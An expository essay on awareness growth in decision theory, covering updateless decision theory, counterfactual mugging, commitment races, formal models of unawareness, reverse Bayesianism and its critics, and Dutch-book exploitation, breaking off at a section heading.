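# Awareness growth in decision theory and its effect on exploitability

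## Background: threats, updateless agents and hypotheses nobody has thought of

Awareness growth occurs when an agent conceives of a possibility for the first time. The topic lies at the intersection of decision theory, game theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief). The usual account of learning does not cover it, because that account assumes that an agent starts with a complete list of the ways the world might be and uses evidence only to adjust its confidence in each. Real agents work from incomplete lists. A chess beginner, for example, can lose a pawn to the en passant rule without ever having considered whether such a rule exists.

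Someone else can add to the hypotheses an agent considers by making a remark, an offer or a threat, and so gain some influence over what the agent does next. This matters most for agents that protect themselves by choosing a plan in advance and sticking to it. Extortion tends not to work against such an agent, but the agent chose its plan using its initial beliefs, which covered only what it could conceive of at the time.

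### Credences, evidence and policies

Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book about reasoning with unknown possibilities, describes a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus or keep pulling the plants up by hand. The book gives no numbers for this example, so the ones here are only for illustration.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A prior is the set of credences an agent holds before receiving some evidence. Suppose the conservationist's prior gives 0.5 to "the moth eats the cactus" and 0.5 to "it doesn't". Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. Hers is 10 if the moth clears the cactus, −5 if she releases it and it fails, and 0 if she leaves things as they are. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes,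 each multiplied by its probability. Releasing the moth has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5, which is higher than the 0 for leaving things as they are.

Now suppose she runs a cage trial first. The trial comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the moth would eat the cactus in the wild and 0.2 if it wouldn't. Conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for evidence, sets the new credence in A to the old credence in A given the evidence E, which is P(A and E) / P(E). A positive trial has prior probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so her credence in success rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and releasing is now worth 7. After a negative trial, her credence falls to 0.2 and releasing is worth −2, so she doesn't release the moth.

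She could have worked all this out before the trial. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every situation the agent might face, and here there are four.

| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Release whatever the trial shows | 2.5 |
| Release only after a positive trial | 3.5 |
| Release only after a negative trial | −1 |
| Never release | 0 |

The best policy prescribes the same act she would choose if she waited for the result, conditionalized and picked the better act. The two methods agree because nothing in the problem reacts to her policy. The moth's appetite doesn't depend on what she would have done had the trial gone the other way. The methods can disagree when an opponent can foresee her plan and react to it.

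### Threats and predictable targets

A threat is an announced act that would harm its target, and usually the threatener too, and is meant to change the target's choice. The announcement is necessary because the threatener would lose by carrying out the act, whereas someone who profits from wrecking a shop can do it without talking to the shopkeeper first.

Suppose an extortionist demands 30 from a shopkeeper and irrevocably commits himself to doing damage worth 100 if the shopkeeper refuses, at a cost to himself of 10. A shopkeeper who takes the threat as given compares losing 30 with losing 100 and pays. An extortionist who foresees this gains 30 by making the threat. If he instead foresees a refusal, he makes no threat, because it would lose him 10. The shopkeeper who would pay therefore loses 30 and the one who would refuse loses nothing, even though refusing is worse than paying by 70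 once the threat has been made.

An agent that pays when threatened is therefore in trouble before any threat arrives. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes consequentialists, meaning agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about, as both bullies and cowards. They threaten whenever the victim might give in and won't retaliate, and they predictably give in to credible threats themselves. Reputation limits this much of the time, since even a consequentialist will refuse to pay if paying would invite enough further threats. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or the reputational effects too weak, for that to matter.

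A policy of refusal doesn't deter extortionists who can't foresee the refusal or don't care about it, and against them the shopkeeper loses the full 100. Whether the policy is worth having depends on how likely each kind of extortionist is, which the shopkeeper can judge beforehand only from the prior.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

An updateful agent conditions on what it observes and then chooses the action that is best according to its new credences. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, whatever it has since observed. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the standard problem for telling them apart. Despite its name, the problem involves no threat.

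Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's decisions, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if Omega had predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

By the prior, before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

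and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, the sum looks very different. The updateful agent gives heads a credence of zero, and all that remains is a choice between losing $100 and keeping it. Nesov points out that someone who had known about the deal could have signed a contract with a third party, with a $1,000 penalty for not paying Omega. He rules that way out by having you hear of the game only after the coin has landed. Either your way of deciding is already the kind that pays, or you aren't in line for the $10,000.

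People disagree about whether paying is rational. In the discussion under Nesov's post, defenders of paying mostly argue that if you would want, before the toss, to be the sort of person who pays, you should pay when asked. Opponents reply that the coin has already landed and the prize is gone. Philosophers have a more general version of this dispute. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a case in which people who take one of two transparent boxes mostly leave with a million dollars, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. He still holds that taking both is rational, because at the moment of choice it is guaranteed to yield $1,000 more. On his view, a pattern of behaviour can be profitable to have and irrational to act on. The threat example doesn't settle the dispute, but it adds a practical reason to care about the profitable pattern, since people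 who can predict an agent's behaviour treat the agent accordingly.

A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* raised an objection that bears more directly on awareness. It involves a second being, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, then paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy as long as p is below about 0.33. (Another commenter, who set the payment at a tenth of the prize rather than Nesov's hundredth, got 9/29, or about 0.31.) The usual answer, which seems right, is that nobody has much reason to expect No-mega. Still, the example shows how much the decision depends on the prior. An agent who has never thought of No-mega will do the arithmetic correctly and conclude that it should pay, even in a world where No-megas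 are common.

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, generalizes this way of choosing into a rule that selects a whole policy by its expected utility under a fixed prior. It goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted in August 2009. Dai wrote from the position of an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input (all its memories and sensory data) and returns an output. The algorithm considers every possible world in which it might receive that input, or in which somebody might predict what it would do with it, and returns the output with the best total over all those worlds. It never sets a world's probability to zero and rescales the rest. In Dai's version of the mugging (which swaps heads and tails), the algorithm still includes the other outcome in the total even when its input shows that the coin has landed unfavorably.

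Such an agent's actions still depend on what it observes, though the weights it used to judge its plan don't change. In Dai's second example, the algorithm must predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The best outputs are the ordinary Bayesian ones, the share of red among the balls that remain.

The 2009 algorithm chose an output for the one input it had received. Dai made the choice of a complete plan explicit in a follow-up post of February 2010, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formal statement. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

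EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. It finds the mapping f* with the highest total before it receives any input, and from then on, given input X, it returns f*(X). McAllister remarks that as long as the agent remembers f*, it need never calculate an expected utility again. For an agent facing extortion this is very convenient. It is less convenient for an agent that left something out of the sum. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, credits UDT with working well on well-defined problems to which the prior gives high probability, and adds that in some senses it "does not learn".

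### Zero probability, catch-alls and unawareness

In the cactus example, the moth might prefer native plants and become a pest itself, which would be worse than failing to control the cactus. Steele and Stefánsson built the example around a conservationist whose decision doesn't take this possibility into account. The example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did wipe out the prickly pear, though other introduced predators turned out less well. There are several quite different ways the native plants might play no part in the conservationist's decision.

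She may have thought of the danger and ruled it out. Her prior then assigns the hypothesis A probability zero, and conditionalization can never raise it, because P(A and E) is zero for any evidence E she might receive.

She may suspect that her list is incomplete and set aside a credence of, say, 0.05 for "something I haven't thought of goes wrong". This is a catch-all hypothesis, and evidence can raise or lower her credence in it like any other. Steele and Stefánsson stress that people learn to recognise the situations in which they are likely to become more aware, although they can't predict what they will become aware of. The catch-all captures that expectation, but it doesn't mention moths or native plants, so it offers little guidance on what to do about them.

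Or the thought may simply not have occurred to her. This is unawareness: not conceiving of a possibility at all. There is no number next to the hypothesis, not even zero, and conditionalization has nothing to work on, since the rule gets every new credence from an old one. If the thought does come to her, she needs some other rule for making room for it. (The best-known candidate, reverse Bayesianism, leaves the ratios between her old credences unchanged.)

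An agent's awareness state is the set of propositions, hypotheses and actions it can currently conceive of. For Steele and Stefánsson, an agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. They therefore count as unaware both early industrialists, who had no notion of a global greenhouse effect, and someone who picks a career and forgets to consider her health. This broad notion of unawareness seems right for questions about exploitation, since an opponent can profit from a lapse of attention as well as from a gap in scientific knowledge.

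One might suspect that unawareness is only a grand name for zero probability, as both lead the agent to disregard the hypothesis. Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who wondered exactly that, and shows that the two produce different choices. His example is a buyer of a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. The seller offers three contracts, identical except for who bears what. These are the buyer's payoffs:

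| Contract | If the lawsuit happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the buyer is liable | 80 | 100 |
| 2: the seller is liable | 100 | 100 |
| 3: the seller is liable, and the buyer compensates the seller if no lawsuit comes | 100 | 80 |

Let q be the buyer's credence in the lawsuit, and suppose she cares only about expected money. Contracts 1, 2 and 3 are then worth 100 − 20q, 100 and 80 + 20q to her. She is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 only if q is 0, and then she strictly prefers contract 2 to contract 3. She is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 only if q is 1. So no credence makes her indifferent between all three. But a buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit sees a payoff of 100 in each contract and is indifferent between them.

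Decision theorists call an event null for an agent if changing what an option yields in that event alone never affects her choices. Schipper proves the general result that an agent gives an event probability zero if and only if the event is null and its negation is not. She is unaware of the event if and only if both the event and its negation are null. He reached the same condition in *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2011), using a framework where the states of the world also describe the agent's own state of mind.

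The proof assumes that looking at an option never makes the agent aware of anything new, and Schipper acknowledges that this assumption is fragile. A buyer who reads a clause about lawsuits is likely to start thinking about lawsuits. Schipper works out what an observer might see in such a case. The agent prefers f to g and g to h, but on reading h she notices something in the fine print and prefers h to f. Asked about f and g again, she picks g. The observer can conclude that she had been unaware of something, but can't tell what it was without further assumptions. This effect is a nuisance for experimenters, but an opponent who drafts the contract can exploit it by choosing whether to mention lawsuits.

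### Commitment races

An agent with plenty of time could think hard and list as many hypotheses as possible before fixing a policy. In a commitment race, each party gains by committing before the other, and so commits before it has thought enough.

Kokotajlo starts from Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Dividing a pie works in much the same way. If one side has visibly bound itself to accept no less than 80 per cent, an opponent who looks only at consequences will settle for 20. Who counts as first depends on how much each agent had learned about the other's commitments when it made its own, not on clock time. An agent that begins by studying its opponent closely may therefore find that it has moved second.

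Kokotajlo regards going updateless as "making a bunch of commitments all at once", which makes it especially attractive in such a race. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which players would do well together by waiting but each does better by grabbing early. Agents benefit as a group from learning more about the world and each other before they commit, but individually they benefit from committing earlier, "when they don't know so much". In his example of how this goes wrong, two AI systems think a little about game theory and each resolves to punish anyone who bullies it, but they pick slightly different definitions of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each mistakes the other's reasonable demand for bullying, and they go to war.

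The natural objection is that agents this clever would foresee the problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that they do weigh the value of further thought, but the incentive to commit first makes them stop thinking sooner than they otherwise would. To the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, he replies that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. He argues informally and doesn't estimate how premature the commitments would be. In 2019 he wrote that he wasn't certain the problem was a big one, but in a note added in September 2020 he ranked it among the most important things to be thinking about. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he says he is now glad he had no way to bind himself to that decision.

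*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) connects the commitment race with unawareness. An agent that commits in a hurry may not only be uncertain about the other party but also lack whole hypotheses about it. For example, it may have no conception of some attitude to fairness that the other party holds, and a prior can't give the right weight to a hypothesis it doesn't contain. The earlier the agent commits, the more hypotheses it is likely to be missing. Since others can also see the advantage of a reputation for updatelessness, the agent is under pressure to become updateless early.

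Macé and colleagues raise the possibility that opponents could use awareness growth against an agent. An extortionist whose threats fail against an updateless agent might instead tell it about a hypothesis it hadn't considered. If the agent ignores the hypothesis, it keeps following a plan made for a world it now knows to be different. If it revises its prior to include the hypothesis, the extortionist has chosen what was added. Such a revision is not conditionalization, and UDT as Dai set it out makes no provision for it. It is unclear how well a fixed prior protects an agent if an opponent can choose what enters it.

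## How credences change when a new hypothesis is added

An agent that hears of a new hypothesis has to decide how much credence to give it and which old credences to cut to make room. This decision can matter a lot if an opponent supplied the hypothesis. But most economists and philosophers who study the decision don't consider opponents. They want to fill a gap in the theory of learning, and they disagree about whether any general rule can fill it.

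### Why conditionalization can't make room

Suppose an agent considers two mutually exclusive hypotheses, X and Y. She gives X a credence of 0.85 and Y a credence of 0.15, so she is certain that one of them is true. Someone then suggests a third hypothesis, Z, which is incompatible with both.

Her certainty forces her credence in Z to be zero. Conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero, so it will stay at zero however well Z predicts what she later sees.

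She also cannot treat the suggestion itself as evidence. To conditionalize on "someone has told me about Z", she would have needed a prior credence in that proposition, but she had never conceived of Z.

### Unawareness in a fixed list of states

Perhaps a richer model of knowledge could represent an agent who has overlooked something, while keeping a single fixed list of possibilities. Economists usually work with a state space, which is a set Ω of complete ways the world might be. An event is a set of states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether such a model has any room for unawareness. They wrote K(E) for the set of states in which the agent knows E and U(E) for the set in which she is unaware of E, and they assumed three things:

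- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of E in particular, though she may know that there is something she is unaware of.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Most models of knowledge also include necessitation, the assumption that the agent knows Ω in every state. Since Ω contains all the states, this means the agent knows every tautology.

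Suppose the agent is unaware of E in some state. By AU introspection, she is unaware of the event U(E). Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E). But by KU introspection, "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, so that event is Ω. She therefore doesn't know Ω, which contradicts necessitation. So she is never unaware of anything.

Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. If the model instead assumes that an agent who knows an event also knows whatever it implies, an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues also tried a much weaker assumption, that an agent who is aware of a proposition knows obvious tautologies about it, such as that it implies itself. Under that assumption, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

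The result was unwelcome because some economists had hoped to model unawareness with an agent who fails to draw inferences from what she observes. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt from Geanakoplos, Watson is in a house where the dog barks if a human intrudes and the cat howls if a dog does. One night he hears nothing. Holmes would infer that there was no intruder, but Watson doesn't, and he still considers every possibility open. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on without end, which looks a lot like unawareness. Yet in the same model Watson is aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which makes no sense.

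Dekel and colleagues blame the use of the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world. They suggest adding subjective states, in which a proposition that the agent hasn't thought of is neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a generalized state-space model that allows several agents to be unaware of different things. Researchers still disagree about how much the theorem rules out. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish three notions of awareness and see no reason why standard state spaces couldn't model two of them. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, shows that slightly weakening one of the axioms avoids the conclusion.

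A theory of changing credences can mostly avoid representing what an agent is unaware of by giving her one state space before the awareness growth and a larger one afterwards. She is aware of everything in her current space, and her earlier unawareness shows up only when we compare the two spaces. The theory then needs a rule for carrying credences from the smaller space to the larger.

### Reverse Bayesianism

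The best-known rule comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They build states out of acts (what the agent can do) and consequences (what can result). A state assigns a consequence to every act. The conservationist with the prickly pear has two acts and initially two consequences, so there are four states.

| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | cleared | cleared | thriving | thriving |
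| Pull plants by hand | cleared | thriving | cleared | thriving |

If she is sure that pulling by hand will never clear the cactus, she gives s1 and s3 probability zero. In Karni and Vierø's terms, all four states are conceivable, but only s2 and s4 are feasible.

Her state space can grow in two ways. She might think of a new consequence, such as the moth ruining the native plants. Two acts with three possible consequences each make nine conceivable states, including the old four. Or she might think of a new act, such as spraying. Three acts with two possible consequences each make eight states, because every old state splits into one in which spraying works and one in which it doesn't.

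Karni and Vierø also cover the case where the agent had conceived of a state but considered it impossible. Their example is the French doctors in Panama who stood hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off. The water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever, but the doctors saw no link between the bowls and the disease. Discovering such a link isn't awareness growth in the strict sense, because the agent had already conceived of the state and given it probability zero. Conditionalization can't handle this discovery either, since it can't raise a probability from zero. Karni and Vierø use the same rule for both cases.

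The rule follows from axioms about preferences. At any one level of awareness, the agent obeys the usual axioms of expected utility theory. For example, mixing two acts with the same third act never reverses her ranking of them. Karni and Vierø add axioms that link her preferences before and after her awareness grows. Invariant risk preferences requires her to keep her ranking of lotteries with known odds over the old consequences. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later showed that this axiom follows from the others. Awareness consistency requires that if two acts have the same outcomes as each other in every new state, she rank them as she did before, by their outcomes in the old states.

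The axiom of awareness consistency fixes the ratios. The agent with credences of 0.85 in X and 0.15 in Y is indifferent between a bet that pays 3 units of utility if X is true and a bet that pays 17 if Y is true, because each has an expected utility of 2.55. If both bets pay nothing when Z is true, they don't differ in the new state, so the axiom requires her to stay indifferent between them when she becomes aware of Z. Then 3 times her new credence in X equals 17 times her new credence in Y, so the ratio is still 17 to 3.

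Reverse Bayesianism is the rule that awareness growth leaves the ratios between an agent's credences in the old possibilities unchanged. If the agent gives the new hypothesis Z a credence of δ, she multiplies each old credence by 1 − δ.

| Credence given to Z | Credence in X | Credence in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.085 | 0.015 |

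The name makes sense if we reverse the change. Suppose the agent gives Z a credence of 0.5 and later learns that Z is false. Conditionalization then raises the credence in X from 0.425 to 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85, its value before Z was added.

When an agent becomes aware of a new act, a slightly different axiom applies, called projection consistency, because the old states split into finer ones. The agent must keep the ratios between her credences in the groups of finer states that correspond to the old states. Together these groups cover the whole space, so her credences in them don't change. If the conservationist thinks of spraying, she still gives 0.5 to the moth eating the cactus, and she only has to divide that 0.5 between "spraying works" and "spraying doesn't work".

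### How much the newcomer gets

Every row of the table above satisfies reverse Bayesianism. The rule determines how the old hypotheses share the remaining credence, but its only requirement for δ is that δ be a credence.

What the agent should do can depend on the value of δ. In the earlier example, releasing the moth was worth 2.5 to the conservationist and leaving things as they were was worth 0. Suppose she now thinks of the danger to the native plants, and gives that outcome a credence of δ and a utility of −20. Releasing the moth is then worth (1 − δ) × 2.5 − 20δ, or 2.5 − 22.5δ, so she should release it only if δ is below about 0.11. Reverse Bayesianism permits either choice because it does not fix δ.

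Karni and Vierø concede that this may look like a serious limitation, but argue that ordinary Bayesianism has the same one. Conditionalization doesn't determine the prior, which Savage's theory derives from the agent's preferences. One could likewise derive δ from her preferences over acts in the expanded space. This seems a fair defence of the rule as a theory of consistent belief, but it is less reassuring for an agent with opponents. She can settle on a prior before she meets any of them, but she has to choose δ each time somebody mentions something new, possibly at that person's prompting.

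A discovery often adds several new states at once. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) partly answers how these states should divide δ, their total probability. Suppose an agent believed that her first act always succeeds and that her second succeeds with probability 0.7. She then discovers that the first act can fail, and gives this a probability of 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism reduces the probabilities of the two old states from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.56 and 0.24. If the acts are also statistically independent, she must divide the 0.2 in the same proportions, with 0.14 for "only the first fails" and 0.06 for "both fail".

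Whether independence holds depends on the acts. Chakravarty and colleagues find independence plausible for groundwater contamination from fracking and fires from importing liquefied gas. They reject it for catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is. Even where independence holds, the agent needs another source for the 0.2, and they assume she learns it from the discovery.

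### When the newcomer bears on the old comparison

A more damaging objection is that the ratios sometimes ought to change. Mahtani's (2020) *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* raises this problem for the general version of the rule that Richard Bradley endorses. Suppose you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and give credence 0.5 to the singer being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also give 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

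Before the new hypothesis was added, the landlord was as likely to be the singer as Bob was, and also as likely as "a tenant". Reverse Bayesianism, applied to all the old propositions at once, requires both equalities to stay true. Bob must then be exactly as likely as "a tenant", so the other tenant gets zero, even though the rule was supposed to make room for that hypothesis.

Mahtani argues that no plausible way of restricting the rule to some of the old propositions, such as those about Bob and the landlord, gives the right results. She thinks one has to consider the attitudes an agent is disposed to have towards propositions the agent is still unaware of. Karni and Vierø's framework avoids the contradiction because the ratios hold between old states and the other tenant is added as a new state. But whoever sets up the model has to decide whether the old state was "Bob is singing" or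 "a tenant is singing", and you had no reason to distinguish these before you thought of the other tenant.

Steele and Stefánsson raise a different difficulty, which arises even when the old possibilities are clearly identified. In one of their cases, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that the two are having an affair and aren't merely friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you hadn't considered. It seems quite reasonable to lower your confidence in an affair relative to an innocent friendship.

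An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that before that evening you gave 0.1 to an affair and 0.9 to friendship. You thought a lie about working late had a probability of 0.51 given an affair but only 0.01 given friendship, since you couldn't think why friends would be so secretive. After seeing your partner, you compared 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.051 with 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, which gives 0.85 to an affair and 0.15 to friendship. Once you think of the party, you see a reason for friends to be secretive. If you raise the probability of the lie given friendship to 0.05, the second product rises to 0.045 and the probability of an affair falls to about 0.53. The old ratio depended on how well each hypothesis explained what you saw, and you judged that before you had thought of the party.

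In another of their cases, a filmgoer expects a foreign-language film that is either a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. The cinema's owner probably prefers films with simple dialogue, and she associates simple dialogue with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. The ratio of her credences in thriller and comedy has changed, even though she has only made a finer distinction among the possibilities she already had.

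### Restricting the rule, or replacing it

Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version of reverse Bayesianism, which applies only to old possibilities whose comparison the new awareness doesn't affect. This handles their cases, but to know whether the rule applies, the agent must already have judged whether the new hypothesis bears on the comparison, and she wanted a rule largely to guide that judgement.

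In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) answers Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises the set of propositions she can entertain, then extends her credences to the new set. In the shower case, she would have to work out how "Bob" and "a tenant" relate to the propositions in her enlarged set before deciding which credence ratios to preserve. Roussos takes Mahtani's cases to show that a theory of the first stage has to come before any rule for the second, including reverse Bayesianism.

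Karni and Vierø accepted that a discovery may rule out some old possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) presents a broader version of their theory, which preserves the ratios of credences only between states that are feasible both before and after the discovery. Its main historical example is the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the motion of matter through the aether. The result led physicists to theories nobody had thought of, and it also ruled out states of the world that had seemed possible.

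They also describe an injured athlete who is considering a painkiller. Without the drug, he is sure that he'll be ready to compete next year but not next month. With it, he gives himself a 50 per cent chance of being ready next month. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive and may end his career, and that he would need rehabilitation in any case, so recovery within a month is now impossible. The remaining states are the old one in which the drug makes no difference and a new one in which it stops him from ever competing again. Because only one old state remains, there is no ratio between old states to preserve, and the generalized rule allows him to divide his credence between the two remaining states in any way that gives neither zero.

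Karni and colleagues compare this with a two-step procedure, in which the athlete first adds the new state and then removes the old one by conditionalization. The final credences can be the same. But if he has to decide about the drug after the first step and before the second, he may still take it, because he still gives some credence to being fit next month. The order in which an agent takes the steps can therefore matter to anyone who can choose when the agent must decide.

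*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a general rule with two steps. The agent first expands her credences to include the new hypothesis, preserving the ratios among the old ones, and then conditions as usual. Someone who elicits her credences only before and after both steps sees the combined effect, which may look like a violation of reverse Bayesianism even though she obeyed it in the first step. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, add that an agent who makes a discovery also learns something about her own earlier unawareness. Their rule lets this change her other beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee that the old ratios are preserved.

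These proposals save the rule by attributing the changed ratios to evidence, including evidence the agent already had but now sees differently. That seems right for the surprise party. But it moves the difficulty to the second step, where the agent has to judge how probable her old evidence is given hypotheses she has only just thought of.

Another option is never to let the agent be certain of "X or Y". De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the common view that catch-all hypotheses are defective, and argues that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth. On her account, an agent who becomes more aware gets better at telling possibilities apart. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, gives an example that illustrates the idea. An agent drawing balls from an urn gives credence 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to some colour she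 hasn't seen yet. After drawing a green ball, she can leave red and blue as they were and split the last quarter into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for colours still unseen. If she handles a new hypothesis this way, she can give it no more credence than the catch-all had, so an agent whose catch-all stood at 0.05 could give Z at most 0.05 until further evidence favoured it.

### Doubts about the prior

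Schipper's main concern in the same paper is that reverse Bayesianism relies heavily on the old prior. He asks why an agent who has just discovered that her picture of the world was incomplete should keep using probability ratios that came from it.

He represents her doubts with second-order beliefs, which are probabilities over possible priors. Suppose she gives 0.99 to a prior on which a proposition p has probability 1/2, and 0.01 to a prior on which it has probability 2/3. Following a theory of Ortoleva's, she adopts the more probable prior and doesn't average them, so her credence in p is 1/2. She then becomes aware of another proposition, q. She can spread credence over the combinations of p and q in many ways that keep p at 1/2, and she divides her 0.99 evenly among a hundred of them. Each gets 0.0099. For the rival prior she considers only one extension, which keeps the full 0.01.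 That is now the most probable single candidate, so she adopts it, and her credence in p jumps to 2/3. (Schipper's preliminary text prints numbers for this extension that would put p at 3/4, apparently by a slip. The figure of 2/3 follows from his definition.)

She has followed reverse Bayesianism at both levels. Her second-order beliefs kept their old proportions, and her new credences are a reverse Bayesian extension of one of the priors she was considering. But to an observer, she appears to have broken the rule. Schipper presents this as both a criticism of reverse Bayesianism and a generalization of it, suited to "transformative" experiences and ideas that make a person reconsider her whole outlook. He remains optimistic about the original rule, mainly because it makes economic models with changing awareness tractable.

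The size of the jump depends heavily on the agent's decision to adopt a single prior. If she had averaged the priors instead, her credence in p would have been about 0.502 both before and after. The example also depends on how many variants of each prior she distinguishes. Still, it shows that a very small doubt, combined with a particular way of selecting beliefs, can produce a large change in her credence in p after someone mentions a proposition that may be unrelated to p.

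Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, points out that several arguments support the standard account of learning from evidence, but there is no satisfactory account of responding to awareness growth. He examines whether the same arguments, some of which concern the bets an agent would accept, can produce one.

### What people do

A few experimenters have tested whether people actually keep their ratios. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024), in *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, studied how people update after events they hadn't foreseen. When the changed situation still contained elements of the old one, participants didn't deviate systematically from reverse Bayesianism. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted a very different one. This contrast fits the objections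 above fairly well, since people keep the old ratios when they have reason to think that the old relationships still hold.

An earlier version of the study, *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, describes two pre-registered experiments. It adds that participants didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way of foreseeing one, so they don't appear to have reserved any credence for a catch-all. Ma and Schipper had earlier tested the assumption that attitudes to risk stay the same when awareness changes, and they couldn't reject it. As Schipper notes, their subjects only became aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries, which is a much smaller change than meeting an idea that changes somebody's outlook. Neither result shows that keeping the ratios is rational, but together they suggest that an opponent could often predict how a person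 will adjust their credences to include an ordinary new possibility.

### When somebody else chooses the hypothesis

Reverse Bayesianism takes the new hypothesis as given, wherever it came from. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers the objection that this is a mistake in games, where another player may have expanded the state space strategically. In the model, a principal offers contracts to an agent without knowing the agent's type, and may become aware of further types. She may then be able to rule some of them out, so the model imposes reverse Bayesianism only on the types she can't rule out.

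The same reasoning applies when the source of a suggestion favours one old hypothesis without ruling out the other. Suppose the agent with credence 0.85 in X and 0.15 in Y believes that the speaker would have mentioned Z with probability 0.1 if X were true and 0.9 if Y were true. If she takes the remark into account after expanding her state space, the odds of X to Y fall from 17 to 3 to 17 to 27, whatever credence she gives to Z. If she only makes room for Z and keeps the old ratio, she ignores the evidence that the speaker chose to mention it, and she keeps betting heavily on X against someone who may know better.

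## Bets and trades that profit from a change in awareness

Someone who chooses which hypothesis to mention to an agent can also choose what to buy from her or sell to her beforehand, and so profit from the way her credences move. The oldest notion of exploitation in decision theory involves a bookmaker who does this. His standard tool is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. The examples here assume that an agent with credence p in a proposition will buy or sell, for p, a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true.

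David Lewis argued for conditionalization by showing how a bookmaker can profit from an agent who plans to violate it. Suppose an agent's conditional credence in A given E is 0.5, but she plans to raise her credence in A to 0.7 if she learns E. The bookmaker pays her 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if A is true, and they agree to cancel it and return the price if E is false. If she learns E, he sells the bet back to her for 0.70 and keeps 0.20. He also places a side bet in advance so that he profits if E is false. If her credence in E is 0.5, he pays her 0.10 for a bet that pays 0.20 if E is false, and he then makes 0.10 either way. An agent who plans to conditionalize is safe from this. The bookmaker uses only her credences and her plan, which she knows as well as he does, so many philosophers blame the plan for the loss.

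### Selling a bet, hearing of Z and buying it back

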